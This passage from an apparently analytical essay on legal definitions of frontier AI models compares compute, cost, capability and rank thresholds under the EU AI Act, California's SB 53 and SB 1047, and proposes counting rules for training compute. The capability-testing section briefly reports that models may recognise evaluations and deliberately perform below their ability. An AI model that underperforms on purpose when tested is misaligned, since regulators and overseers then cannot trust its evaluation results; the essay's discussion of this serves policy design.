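But a provider may be able to delay compliance by calling a new model an update. Providers that put a model on the EU market before August 2, 2025 have until August 2, 2027 to comply, and the guidelines apply this grace period to the model's whole lifecycle. Clifford Chance's *Is the AI Act Any Clearer with Respect to GPAI Models?* (2025), a law firm's note, says this supports the argument that a provider keeps the grace period even if it later modifies the model. Suppose a provider pre-trained a model with 3×10^25 operations, released it in June 2025,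 added 4×10^25 operations of reinforcement learning in 2026 and sold the result under a new name. On the Commission's reading, this is still the June 2025 model, and the provider has until August 2027 to comply.

If another company had done the same training on the same model, it would have had duties immediately. The guidelines treat an outside modifier as the provider of the modified model if it uses more than a third of the original compute, here 10^25 operations. They also presume that a model built on one with systemic risk has high-impact capabilities. According to Clifford Chance, earlier working documents applied the one-third test to the original provider as well. The Commission apparently dropped that part, which was the obvious way to address this move.

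Under the one-third test, an outsider's limit depends on whether it knows the original model's compute. One that neither knows nor can estimate that figure must use a third of the legal threshold as its limit, about 3.3×10^24 operations for a model with systemic risk. If the original model took 3×10^26, an outsider that knows this can use up to 10^26 operations before it becomes a provider, about thirty times as much as one that doesn't. The vetoed SB 1047 avoided this problem with a fixed threshold. Fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3×10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million, would have produced another covered model. The Commission chose a relative test because the same amount of new data takes more compute on a larger model.

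This question came up in practice in August 2026, when AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* reported that OpenAI had published the required summary of training content for GPT 5.6 Luna but not for GPT 5.6 Sol. If Luna is the base model for Sol, one summary may be enough. The lab did not know whether Luna was the base model, but leaned towards treating the two as separate models because both are at the frontier. The EU's AI Office can now demand the answer, because it has had formal powers to request information since August 2, 2026 (Wilson Sonsini, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026).

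A court may reject the same-model rule. The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the act authoritatively. The Future of Life Institute's *Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* cites recital 97, under which developers may modify or fine-tune models "into new models". A judge could conclude that enough training makes a new model, whoever does it.

Changes in engineering are also making the rule fit less well. Caputo (2025) saw increasing evidence that progress through ever larger pre-training runs was ending, with serious consequences for regulation that assumed it would continue. The more a model's ability comes from later training, the less two releases have in common just because they share a pre-training run. The guidelines mention distillation among the techniques that make a model hard to delineate, but don't settle whether the student is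 the same model as its teacher. They also leave unclear whether training old weights on an enormous new dataset is an update or a second large pre-training run.

In California, by contrast, a frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys either a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one, so calling a release an update does not by itself remove the duty. The weak point is the word "substantially", because a large frontier developer decides for itself when a modification is big enough, though it must describe its method in its published framework. Smaller frontier developers do not need a framework, and the statute sets no test for them.

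### A model that never reaches the market

The AI Act does not cover a model in research or prototyping before release, so a company might keep its strongest model in-house and describe it as research.

The act and the guidelines limit this in two ways. If a company builds its own model into a product and sells it, the law treats the model as placed on the market. Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice* calls this provision "rather hidden" and says it is regrettable that the guidelines do not explain how far it goes. The European Commission also regards a model as placed on the market if the company uses it for internal processes that are essential to a product or service for others, or that affect the rights of people in the EU. A company whose unreleased model screens every customer request has probably placed it on the market. A company that uses one only to design its next model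 has a good argument that it hasn't. The case is less clear for a company that trains its commercial model on an unreleased model's outputs, because the product could not exist without the unreleased model but customers never use that model.

The label makes much less difference in California, where a model's status depends on its training, not its release. A large frontier developer's duties cover internal use, and it must send summaries to the state every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. The company does avoid the public transparency report, which is due only when it deploys the model to a third party. Giving a third party access primarily to develop or evaluate the model does not count as deployment, so a company could delay the report for some time by presenting extensive partner access as evaluation.

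### Whether "AI model" is clear enough to build on

Two of these disputes, over cooperating models and over versions, arise because nobody has settled where one model ends and another begins. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart described the general difficulty in his 1953 inaugural lecture at Oxford. Learning that a thing belongs to a certain family helps only someone who already has a clear idea of the family. Hart thought that many legal terms, including "right" and "corporation", belong to no family clearer than the terms themselves. He proposed setting out the conditions under which a whole sentence is true, such as one stating that a company owes somebody ten pounds, instead of asking what a corporation is.

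Later defenders of definition by genus, drawing on the philosopher Peter Hacker, reply that it still works better than Hart's method in a number of cases. The reply has some force for a drafter, because a statute can also define an obscure genus, and that definition then binds everyone.

"AI model" looks like the sort of genus Hart had in mind. For *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) screened 896 academic papers and read more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents. They found 83 definitions of "AI system" and related terms but only 43 of "AI model" and related terms, many of which define a model only as part of a system. The AI Act does not define "AI model", as Mondaq's *European Commission issues guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* notes. California does, but as a kind of system, in words close to the OECD's definition of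 an AI system.

The line between model and system can decide who is liable. Sun and colleagues describe a Chinese case in which a court convicted the developers of AlienChat, a chat application, of producing obscene material. The court found that the application's components had drawn out the behaviour, and it blamed the application's developers rather than the underlying model.

Sun and colleagues propose that, for today's neural networks, a model should mean the trained parameters and their architecture, and a system should mean the model plus other components, including an interface for inputs and outputs. A legislature could adopt these definitions now, and they would meet Hart's objection reasonably well. They would also make the eight-model assistant legally safer for its developer, because eight separately trained sets of parameters would plainly be eight models, and California would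 lose its one argument for adding them together. With a clear genus, honest companies can see where they stand, but others can also see how to split up a model to stay under the threshold.

In *Defining the scope of AI regulations* (2023), Jonas Schuett argues that lawmakers should not use the term "artificial intelligence" to set a law's scope, because existing definitions of it do not meet the most important requirements for legal definitions. He recommends that they instead identify the risks they want to reduce and define the sources of those risks, which may be technical approaches such as reinforcement learning, applications such as facial recognition, or capabilities such as physically interacting with the environment.

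This criticism applies less to the frontier laws than to a general AI statute. Whether a spreadsheet counts as AI does not matter under SB 53, because the law covers only models trained with more than 10^26 operations. A drafter persuaded by Schuett could replace "artificial intelligence" with "software whose parameters the developer adjusted using more than 10^26 operations". Coverage would barely change, though someone would still have to decide whether the assistant is one piece of software or eight.

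### Making the company the genus

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose a law that doesn't need to settle what counts as one model. Their sample text covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on "covered artificial intelligence research and development" in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. A covered company would regularly disclose any major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies it had found in anything it was training, storing or deploying. Between those reports, it would also disclose major decisions, whether it called the result a new model, an update or a new system. This is close to Hart's advice, because the law states when a company must report rather than what a model is.

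The last three of the four relabelling moves would not help a company avoid such a text, because developers spend money on eight small models, updates and unreleased research just as they do on one large model. The first move, calling a general model narrow, could still help, because the sample text covers only work on models meant for a wide range of intellectual tasks. But the text includes work with the "express or foreseeable aim" of producing such models, so a company could not avoid it by keeping its aims out of its documents.

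Ball and Ramakrishnan also argue that some dangers don't come from any single model. A company may guard a valuable training method so badly that a foreign government steals it, or fail to vet an employee who sabotages its safety systems. It may also own a highly capable agent that lacks dangerous biological knowledge and a much weaker model that has it, and the two together may be riskier than either alone. They compare AI developers with banks, which American law often regulates as institutions because their products change quickly and a failure of process can suddenly make a safe product dangerous. They expect the leading companies to change more slowly than the leading models, so a company-based trigger would need less updating.

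Companies could restructure to avoid being covered. The sample text applies to "an individual or entity" and has no clause on affiliates, so a group could put $700 million of research into each of two subsidiaries and, read literally, the text would cover neither. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that courts and regulators already have tools against such schemes, such as veil piercing (holding owners responsible for a company's obligations) and the common control tests of banking law. They add that evasion would be conspicuous among so few companies. They are probably right about crude schemes, but courts pierce the veil reluctantly and only after the event. A safer statute would add up the spending of all affiliates, as SB 53 does with revenue. Even then, a control test would miss research that a company pays for at a partner it does not control.

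The objection about small developers is harder to answer, because a spending test cannot cover developers that spend little. A company that distils a dangerous model for $30 million is far below $1 billion, and no rule about affiliates will bring it in. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that dangerous abilities may spread to models well behind the frontier. They maintain that the leading companies would still need their own rules, but admit they have no very good answer for the rest. Their proposal would, however, cover the laboratory with $20 million in revenue and $4 billion in AI spending over three years, because it must have spent more than $1 billion in at least one of those years. The state laws and the FRONTIER Act do not treat that laboratory as large.

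According to Lawfare, people inside the US executive branch are considering a self-regulatory organization for AI, an industry body whose rules would have the force of law. All frontier developers would have to follow those rules, so somebody would still have to define "frontier developer".

Ball and Ramakrishnan also describe a compromise, in which a developer becomes subject to the law by training one model above 10^26 operations, and its duties then cover its activities as a whole. SB 53 adopts this only in part, because the framework, the transparency reports and the mandatory incident reports concern only a developer's frontier models. A company that has crossed the threshold once can therefore release a more capable model trained with 6×10^25 operations without publishing a transparency report on it. California could change this by using "foundation model" instead of "frontier model"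 in those duties, as it already does in the whistleblower chapter. The law would still not cover a company that had never trained a model above 10^26 operations.

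## Choosing between compute, cost, capability and rank as the test

Training compute is the usual differentia in these laws, but a drafter could choose others. The table shows how well seven of them meet the four tests for a draft definition.

| Differentia | Does it match the law's purpose? | Can a developer know its status before training? | Can an outsider check it? | What capability does escape cost? |
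|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Loosely | Yes | Yes, with access to records | A lot if training methods stay the same, otherwise little |
| Training cost | More loosely than compute | Roughly | Partly, since prices are open to argument | Less each year, as computing gets cheaper |
| Parameters or amount of data | Loosely | Yes | Yes, with access to records | Little, since more of one makes up for less of the other |
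| Measured capability | Closely | No | Only with access to the model and skilled testers | A lot if the test is sound |
| Developer's knowledge or intent | Indirectly | Yes | Poorly | None |
| Number of users | Only for harms that grow with use | No | Mostly, after release | None, but the developer loses customers |
| Rank among the best | Closely | No, because it depends on rivals | Only with data on every leading developer | The developer has to fall behind |

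Compute does well on the middle two tests and poorly on the first. Capability and rank do the reverse.

### The case for compute

Heim and Koessler give the strongest defence of compute. It is a single number, counted in operations, and that unit does not change over time. A benchmark (a standard set of test questions or tasks) can go out of date, because nearly every model may pass one that separated the best models two years earlier. Developers also know the approximate compute total before training begins, so a law can impose duties during training, such as protecting the model's weights from theft, that a test of the finished model would trigger too late.

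They also point out that a developer can often lower a model's score on a particular benchmark without making the model much less useful. But to use less training compute, the developer has to accept a weaker model unless it has a better training method.

How much weaker the model becomes depends on the size of the cut. In an early scaling law that OpenAI researchers published in 2020, loss is proportional to compute raised to the power of −0.05. By that formula, a company that planned to use 3×10^26 operations but stopped just short of 10^26 would have a loss about 6% higher, giving up roughly half the improvement from a tenfold increase in compute. A company that planned 1.05×10^26 and trimmed the run to 0.99×10^26 would raise its loss by only 0.3%, which its customers would hardly notice.

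The defence therefore works well against developers far above the threshold but poorly against those just above it. I don't think the second group matters much to the law's purpose, because their trimmed models resemble ones the legislature had already chosen to leave out.

### A proxy for a proxy

*Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* objects that compute is a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk, and that definitions with nested proxies can easily stop serving their purpose. Including loss as a step between compute and capability gives three links from compute to risk. Suppose that each link has a correlation of 0.8, which would be high, and that compute has no other connection with risk. The correlation between compute and risk would then be 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.51, and compute would account for only about a quarter of the variation in risk.

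The link from capability to risk is especially weak, because risk also depends on factors outside the model that a legislature can't infer from an operation count. Heim and Koessler mention how many malicious people are willing and able to use AI, whether AI helps attackers more than defenders, and how well institutions cope with attacks and failures.

Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, makes the problem worse. It is usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The evidence connecting compute with capability comes mostly from years when developers used more compute simply to get better models. Once legal duties begin at 10^26 operations, some developers have a reason to stay below that number, and those with the best alternatives to compute can do so most easily. A growing share of the models just below the threshold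 will then be more capable than their compute suggests, and a regulator who relied on the old relationship would underestimate them.

This effect is stronger when the duties are more burdensome. SB 53 mostly requires developers to publish documents and report incidents, and few companies would weaken their main product to avoid that. A licence requirement or a limit on training would give them a much stronger incentive to do so. Heim and Koessler therefore want crude measures to trigger only light, provisional requirements, and more accurate measures to determine when the burdensome ones apply.

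### Parameters and data

A threshold based on parameters or data alone is easier to game than one based on compute, which depends on the product of the two. If a law covered models with more than 100 billion parameters, a developer could build one with 90 billion and train it on more text, using the same compute. *Legal Considerations* nevertheless describes these figures as somewhat useful backups to compute. They work best when exceeding any one threshold is enough for a model to be covered, because a developer must then keep every figure low to avoid the law. If a model had to exceed every threshold, a developer could avoid the law by keeping just one figure low.

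Executive Order 14110 set a lower compute threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences, but Heim and Koessler are unsure whether compute is a suitable test for them. Specialised biological tools generally need about a hundredth of the compute that general models do, their abilities depend much more on data quality, and their scaling laws are not well established. A threshold low enough to include the dangerous tools might also include many university laboratories.

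### Measuring capability directly

A capability test removes one of the proxies. A developer does not escape it by finding a cheaper training method, because the test concerns what the model can do.

A model's score depends on how thoroughly it is tested. Suppose a model succeeds at each of a hundred hacking tasks one time in ten. With one attempt at each task, it will score about 10%. With twenty independent attempts, it will succeed at least once on about 88% of the tasks, since 1 − 0.9^20 is 0.88. If a statute covered models that score above 50%, the developer could determine whether the model was covered by choosing the number of attempts. It would also choose the prompts, time limit and tools. Heim and Koessler recommend that thorough evaluations include fine-tuning and similar enhancements to bring out the model's full capabilities, but a developer hoping for a low score has reason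 to skip them.

Recent models also often recognise when they are being evaluated, and may then behave more cautiously than in ordinary use or perform below their ability. A low score is therefore weaker evidence than a high one. Completing a difficult attack shows that a model can do it, but a model that fails may be incapable, poorly tested or holding back. This is a reason to use capability tests more readily to bring models under a law than to release them from it. Under the EU AI Act, a provider that wants to rebut the presumption of high-impact capabilities has to rely on the weaker evidence, so the Commission should ask who ran the tests and how.

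A statute could reduce the developer's control over the test result by giving an outside evaluator full access to the model and counting the best result anyone obtains. But the developer would still be unsure of its duties when planning the training run.

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, consider limiting risk itself, meaning the likelihood and severity of harm, as other industries do. American aviation rules allow a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing no more than once in a billion flight-hours, and British nuclear regulators consider a plant unacceptable if it exposes a member of the public to more than a one-in-10,000 risk of death per year. Unlike a compute or capability test, a risk test could leave out a very capable model that is demonstrably safe. But Koessler and colleagues find estimates of AI risk too unreliable to decide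 such questions, and warn that a risk limit may encourage companies to produce artificially low estimates. They recommend using risk limits to help set capability thresholds, then relying mainly on those thresholds.

Heim and Koessler would keep compute as the first filter and base the precautions developers must take on a model's capabilities. The drawback is that nobody has to examine a model below the compute threshold. Lowering the threshold is the simplest remedy, and it need not be very burdensome. By CSIS's count in May 2026, lowering it from 10^26 to 10^25 operations would have added about fifteen models.

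### What the developer knows, and who uses the model

Intent is useful for applying a law early. Executive Order 14110 imposed reporting duties on companies "demonstrating an intent to develop" a covered model, and SB 53 covers developers that intend to exceed its threshold. In both, intent determines when the duties start, and a separate test determines which models are covered.

A developer's knowledge is a riskier differentia. If a law covered a model only when its developer knew it could help with biological weapons, a company could avoid the law by never testing for that ability. "Knew or should have known" is better, because a court can then ask what a competent developer would have discovered. The regulator would still have to reconstruct what the company knew from the company's own records.

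*Legal Considerations* also discusses defining frontier models by what regulators do not yet know about them. There is a precedent in American chemicals law. The Environmental Protection Agency lists substances that companies have made in the United States, and any substance not on the list is legally "new" and needs clearance before manufacture. A similar law for AI would cover a model until regulators understood its abilities and risks, which fits the ordinary meaning of "frontier" fairly well. But the law would need another provision to cover models that regulators understand and know to be dangerous. It would also need a procedure for deciding when a model had become familiar, and developers would have an incentive to present each new model as a variation on a familiar one.

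The number of users is a reasonable measure for harms that increase with use, such as biased advice or the effects of a widespread failure. The EU's Digital Services Act uses it to identify very large online platforms, defined as those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. User numbers are a poor measure of catastrophic misuse, for which one user may be enough, and they miss models that a company uses only internally. Heim and Koessler suggest combining user numbers with compute so that a law covers the most widely used models. If meeting either test is enough, the developer of a widely used model can't evade the law by training it with less compute.

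### SB 1047's two definitions

If a definition joins two conditions with "and", a developer can escape it by failing whichever is easier to fail, but if it joins them with "or", the developer has to fail both. Adding a condition with "and" can therefore narrow a definition but never widen it, and adding one with "or" can widen it but never narrow it.

California's SB 1047 changed its test in 2024. The version the state Senate passed in May covered a model if its training took more than 10^26 operations, or if it used enough compute that it "could reasonably be expected" to perform as well on common benchmarks as a model trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. The second criterion was meant to cover future models that reached the same abilities with less compute because of better methods.

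The wording of this alternative had two problems. It compared future models with a 2024 model trained on more than 10^26 operations, but no such model was known to exist in 2024, so someone would have had to estimate the scores of a hypothetical one. It also depended on what a developer could expect from a given quantity of compute, which is not quite the same as what the model can do. Suppose a company used 10^24 operations and an unusual training method to match the hypothetical model. The company could argue that nobody would reasonably have expected such a result from so little compute, and the state would answer that the expectation should take account of the company's method. A drafter could avoid this argument by referring directly to the model's performance.

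Comparing models with those of 2024 also meant that the definition would cover more models as training improved. By 2030, a model of 2024 quality might be quite ordinary, but its developer would still have been subject to the law.

After opponents argued that the bill would stifle innovation, the legislature removed the alternative and added a cost condition. The final version covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations if the computing cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices, as the developer reasonably assessed them. A separate clause covered fine-tuned versions. *Legal Considerations* explains that the May version guarded against under-inclusion, while the final version guarded against over-inclusion by leaving out models that become cheap to train.

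The cost condition is effectively another compute threshold, because the cost is the number of operations multiplied by their price. As prices fall, $100 million buys more operations and the threshold rises. Heim and Koessler estimate that the amount of computing a dollar buys doubles about every 2.1 years. At that rate, and at their price of $70 million for 10^26 operations, the cost condition would have excluded every model below about 1.4×10^26 operations in 2024, and every model below about 5.7×10^26 a little over four years later. At the price of more than $100 million given in *Legal Considerations*, it would at first have excluded nothing. Because the two estimates differ so much, a developer near the threshold would have had considerable room to choose a price that suited it.

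The final bill, which Governor Newsom vetoed, would also have let California's Government Operations Agency change the compute threshold from 2027, but not the $100 million cost threshold. If training methods improved and the agency lowered the compute threshold to 10^25 operations, the law would still have excluded a model that cost only $7 million to train. The agency could have raised the effective threshold freely, but lowered it only to the number of operations that $100 million would buy. That number would have risen every year, while the compute needed for a given capability fell.

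SB 53 also became narrower during its passage. A California State Assembly committee analysis describes an amendment that added a $100 million annual revenue threshold to the definition of a large developer, "in addition to the current compute threshold", to avoid burdening smaller start-ups. A later Assembly analysis records that the legislature raised the revenue threshold to $500 million and excluded foundation models below the compute threshold to meet opponents' concerns. The legislature also removed the attorney general's power to adjust by regulation which developers the bill covered.

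Such amendments respond to a real problem. At Heim and Koessler's rate, a training run of 10^25 operations that cost $7 million in 2024 would cost less than $1 million by late 2030, so a fixed compute threshold would gradually include small companies. The investor David Sacks made this complaint in October 2026 about a draft federal bill with a threshold of 10^25, which he said Anthropic had written. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he predicted that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". He would be right if compute were the only test, but a separate test of developer size, like the one in Anthropic's published proposal, prevents most of this. A size test is also better than a training-cost condition, since a large company can't escape it by training more cheaply.

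### Executive Order 14110's two layers

President Biden's order used a broad definition to describe dangerous models and an interim numerical threshold to identify them. The definition covered general models with tens of billions of parameters that performed well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Its examples were making it much easier for non-experts to create chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks by automatically finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, and evading human control through deception.

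The order required the Department of Commerce to set technical conditions for the reporting duties and update them regularly. Until it did, the threshold was 10^26 training operations, or 10^23 for biological models. A model trained with 5×10^25 operations that could help an amateur make a nerve agent would therefore have met the broad definition if it had enough parameters, but its developer would not have had to report it under the interim test.

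The broad definition still established what the compute threshold was supposed to represent, and Commerce could have replaced compute with a different technical test if it stopped being a good measure. SB 1047's agency could only have changed the numbers. On paper, apart from its parameter minimum, the order is the better model for a statute. It would let developers rely on a definite threshold at any given time while giving the regulator a reason and a means to change it. But the definition and the threshold both depended on a single executive order, and President Trump removed them together when he revoked it.

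### Comparing models and companies with the best

Article 3(64) of the EU AI Act uses rank as its test, comparing a model's capabilities with those "recorded in the most advanced general-purpose AI models" without giving a date. Heim and Koessler infer that the comparison moves with the frontier, since lawmakers who meant the best models at a particular time would have said so. Koessler and colleagues make a similar point about a British definition of frontier AI, which referred to "today's most advanced models" in 2023 but dropped "today's" in 2024.

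A test that compares models with the most advanced ones at the time can't become obsolete in the way a compute threshold can. In 2024, Heim and Koessler described 10^26 operations as above the frontier, but by 2026 some models trained with fewer operations had advanced the frontier. Article 3(64), which makes this kind of comparison, would still apply to the leading models even if all of them had used less than 10^25 operations.

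Read strictly, the article covers only the best model and any that equal it, so a model that is 2% worse would escape. The Commission presumably has to allow a margin, but the Act does not specify one. The word "recorded" also leaves unclear whether the comparison includes an unreleased model whose abilities only its developer has measured. If it does, a company might argue that its public model no longer matches the most advanced models because the company has a better one in-house.

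A rank test also stops covering a model once others overtake it, even though the older model can do as much damage as before. That may be reasonable if society has learned to cope with such models. If it hasn't, Heim and Koessler think a threshold below the frontier could be justified.

California's proposed Keeping Human Control of AI Act would rank companies instead. Senator Josh Becker said that the bill would apply to the five labs moving fastest, but did not name them. He announced it on December 4, 2026, in the video *Senator Becker introduces first-of-its-kind AI pacing legislation*, and Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) reports that he introduced it on December 7. The bill would limit the share of computing power that leading developers devote to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors. It would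 also make developers wait before using new models internally to train others.

"Moving fastest" is the newspaper's paraphrase of Becker, and a statute would have to specify what to measure. A lab that goes from mediocre to good in six months may be moving faster than the leader, which has less room to improve. The law should rank developers by capability if it aims to restrain the most capable ones, or by improvement over a fixed period if it aims to slow sudden progress. Ranking by improvement will sometimes include a company that is well behind.

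Ranking labs by speed could also make the law undermine itself. If the caps slow the five labs down, a sixth may be moving faster than one of them when the state recalculates the list. The slower lab would then be released from the caps because it obeyed them. A minimum period of coverage would help.

A fixed number of places is arbitrary in another way. The law would cover five labs even if only two were dangerous, and would leave out the sixth even if it was nearly identical to the fifth. No developer could be certain of its status in advance, because that would depend on its rivals' unpublished work. But a company can avoid a compute threshold by training more efficiently, while it could leave a list of five only if another company overtook it. If every leading company learned to train its models with 9×10^25 operations, SB 53 would cover none of those models, but the list would still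 cover five companies.

### What precision buys

In his 1992 article *Rules Versus Standards*, the legal economist Louis Kaplow distinguishes rules from standards by whether the law's content is decided before or after people act. A speed limit of 55 miles per hour is a rule because it fixes the illegal speeds in advance, whereas a ban on driving at an excessive speed is a standard because a court decides afterwards whether a particular speed was excessive. Rules generally cost more to write, but standards cost more to apply because people need advice about what they mean and courts must interpret them in each case. Rules are therefore preferable when the same question comes up often.

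A rule may still suit frontier models, even though that reasoning might favor a standard because only a few companies train them. These companies commit tens or hundreds of millions of dollars before they have a model that anyone could judge, so uncertainty at that stage is expensive. The 10^26 rule was also cheap to write, because its drafters did not first work out where the danger begins, but in skipping that work they accepted more mistakes in what it covers.

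A precise threshold also lets a developer work out exactly how much to change. Suppose that complying with a law costs $5 million. Under a rule with a threshold of 10^26, a company that reduces its training run from 1.01×10^26 to 0.99×10^26 operations saves the whole $5 million. Under a standard, the same reduction might lower the probability of coverage from 60% to 59%, for an expected saving of $50,000, so the company has much less reason to make it. But under the standard, a company with a harmless model and a 20% chance of coverage faces an expected cost of $1 million, plus its lawyers' fees.

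Kaplow points out that people often blame rules for faults that come from simplicity, but a rule can be complex. A legislature could give points for each item in the EU's Annex XIII, such as compute, benchmark results and users, and cover every model with more than 60 points. This rule would be nearly as predictable as a single number and might misclassify fewer models, but it would take much more work to write, and developers could still keep their models' scores at 60 or below.

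Regulators can also turn a standard into rules later. The EU's data protection law requires an impact assessment for processing personal data "on a large scale". Heim and Koessler note that member states have since adopted different numerical thresholds, mostly based on how many people's data is involved. This gave companies more precise rules, but whether processing counts as large-scale came to depend on the country.

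The best test for a new frontier AI law is probably a compute threshold with a capability standard as an alternative. The law could cover any foundation model that took more than 10^25 operations to train, "or that the agency determines has capabilities equivalent to the most advanced of those models". The agency would have to publish its reasons, and its decision would apply only from the date of publication. A developer below the threshold would know that it had no duties until it received a decision, but it could not keep a frontier model outside the law just by training it with less compute.

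## Writing the rule for counting training compute

Besides the main training run, the developer of a frontier model uses compute to test designs on small models, generate training text with other models, restart failed runs, and train the main model further on code, exams and conversations. The developer may also have started from weights that another company trained. "More than 10^26 operations" could refer to the sum of all this or to the main run alone, so the law also needs a counting rule that specifies which operations go into the total and which developer they are attributed to.

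### California's sentence and the EU's list

The final text of SB 53, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), requires the compute total to include the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or "other material modifications" that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". A law firm's summary, Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), omits "the developer" and refers to modifications "applied to the model", which could be anyone's. Under that wording, a developer that released an open model at 7×10^25 operations might exceed the threshold because a stranger had trained the model further.

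The sentence does not mention compute used to generate training text with another model, or compute used in runs that the developer abandoned. Since the total "shall include" the listed items, other compute may count too, and a court would have to decide whether the model "was trained using" it. Abandoned runs are hard to include because the statute refers to "the original training run" in the singular. The state has a better argument for counting generated text, because the run could not have gone ahead without it, though few people would describe a finished model writing text as training.

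The EU's rule is fuller. Recital 111 of the AI Act, which Pistillo and Villalobos quote, counts activities intended to enhance a model's capabilities before deployment, and names synthetic data generation among them. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) tell providers to count, as a general rule, all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. That includes:

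- any compute that directly changes the model's parameters;
- compute used to generate private synthetic data, including what the provider throws away, so that a provider that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 counts all 100;
- compute that went into any existing weights the model started from or absorbed.

Providers may leave out:

- compute used to generate synthetic data that is publicly accessible;
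- evaluations and red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses);
- research that helped only by teaching the engineers something;
- the training of a teacher model used in distillation;
- the training of auxiliary models, such as reward models, which score another model's answers;
- recomputation, in which chips repeat earlier arithmetic to save memory.

Under the first exclusion, a provider can reduce its total by publishing its synthetic dataset, because it then no longer has to count the compute used to generate the data. Rivals can then use the data, which is a disadvantage for the provider, but perhaps a small one if the data is a year old or suits only the provider's own model.

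Excluding recomputation makes sense because the repeated arithmetic adds nothing to what the model can do, but it complicates inspection. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the example of a developer that declares a run of 10^25 operations when its chips performed 1.5×10^25. An inspector working from chip records would suspect a false declaration unless the developer had reported the recomputation separately.

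The two laws also differ in which operations they count. SB 53 counts "integer or floating-point" operations, while the AI Act mentions only floating-point ones. Heim and Koessler advised the EU to write just "operations". The Commission counts every floating-point operation equally, whatever its precision, so a provider cannot lower its total by using lower-precision floating-point numbers. But a provider that moved part of its training to integer arithmetic could still argue that the Act does not count those steps, though it could not argue this under SB 53.

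Both totals will be estimates. The Commission lets providers use any estimation method and describes two common ones. A provider can multiply the number of chips by the time they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved, or it can work from the model's design, usually with the formula of six times parameters times tokens. The estimate has to be accurate to within 30% in the provider's best judgement. A provider that estimates 7.8×10^24 may therefore have used 1.01×10^25, which is above the threshold for the presumption of high-impact capabilities. Under the "best judgement" standard, a provider may not deliberately choose the low figure, but a regulator would struggle to prove that it had.

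### Seven principles and the loopholes they address

*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) proposes seven principles for laws that use training cost or compute as a threshold. Some close loopholes, while others are exemptions that would become loopholes without a further safeguard.

| Principle | Loophole or problem it addresses |
|---|---|
| Count all the compute and technical costs of a project | A developer moves work into a stage that the rule leaves out, such as preparing data or training a teacher model |
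| Leave out open resources that the developer got free from others | Nobody can trace the compute behind every open model and dataset. A developer might release its own half-trained model to erase the cost, so its recent releases should still count |
| Leave out work done only to reduce risks to society | Developers would otherwise save compute by skimping on safety. They must justify each exemption so that they can't pass off ordinary training as safety work |
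| Allow reasonable estimates | A developer cannot know exactly how much compute a supplier used. It must document its method so that it can't simply pick a convenient figure |
| Require itemised reports that an auditor can check | A single unexplained total can hide omissions |
| Set separate thresholds for cost and compute, either of which is enough | A developer reduces one by increasing the other, for example by paying people to write data that a model could have generated |
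| Update thresholds and accounting standards regularly | Developers adopt techniques that the old rule does not mention |

Casper and colleagues use the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 to show why the first principle is needed. Its developer reported direct costs of less than $6 million, but that figure left out the cost of training DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model whose outputs V3 had partly learned from. The EU's rule would also leave out R1's training, because it doesn't count compute used to train teacher models. A company could therefore train a very large teacher, never release it, sell only the student, and report a small compute total in the EU.

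They also criticise the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, whose guidance would leave recomputation and discarded branches of development out of the count. Their objection to leaving out discarded branches is stronger, because a developer that trains four versions and keeps the best has used all four to get it, whereas recomputation leaves the finished model unchanged.

The exemption for safety work will be hard to apply. Training a model to refuse criminal requests may qualify, but training it to follow instructions more faithfully makes it safer in some respects and more useful in nearly all. A developer close to the threshold has a strong incentive to describe such training as safety work. Casper and colleagues exempt only work that does not also enhance capabilities, so a strict auditor would count most of it.

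### One ledger, three totals

Suppose a company's records show four uses of compute for one model. The company ran another company's open model to produce synthetic data, and that data remains unpublished. It also abandoned two early runs after they became unstable, and kept nothing from them except what it had learned.

| Item | Operations | SB 53's express list | EU guidelines | Casper and colleagues |
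|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 7×10^25 | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| Reinforcement learning | 2.5×10^25 | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| Synthetic data made by another model | 1×10^25 | Not mentioned | Counts | Counts |
| Abandoned runs | 2×10^25 | Not mentioned | Does not count | Counts |
| Total | | 9.5×10^25 | 1.05×10^26 | 1.25×10^26 |

If the threshold is 10^26, the law doesn't cover the model under the first count but does under the other two. Under the EU's method, the company could bring its total back down to 9.5×10^25 by publishing the synthetic data. If the company had used its own private teacher model, which took 5×10^25 operations to train, the total would rise to 1.75×10^26 under Casper and colleagues' method but stay at 1.05×10^26 under the EU's.

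The compute used to generate synthetic training data should count as training compute. Synthetic data improves the model in the same way as other training data, and if the law ignores the compute used to generate it, developers have a reason to move as much work as possible from training to data generation.

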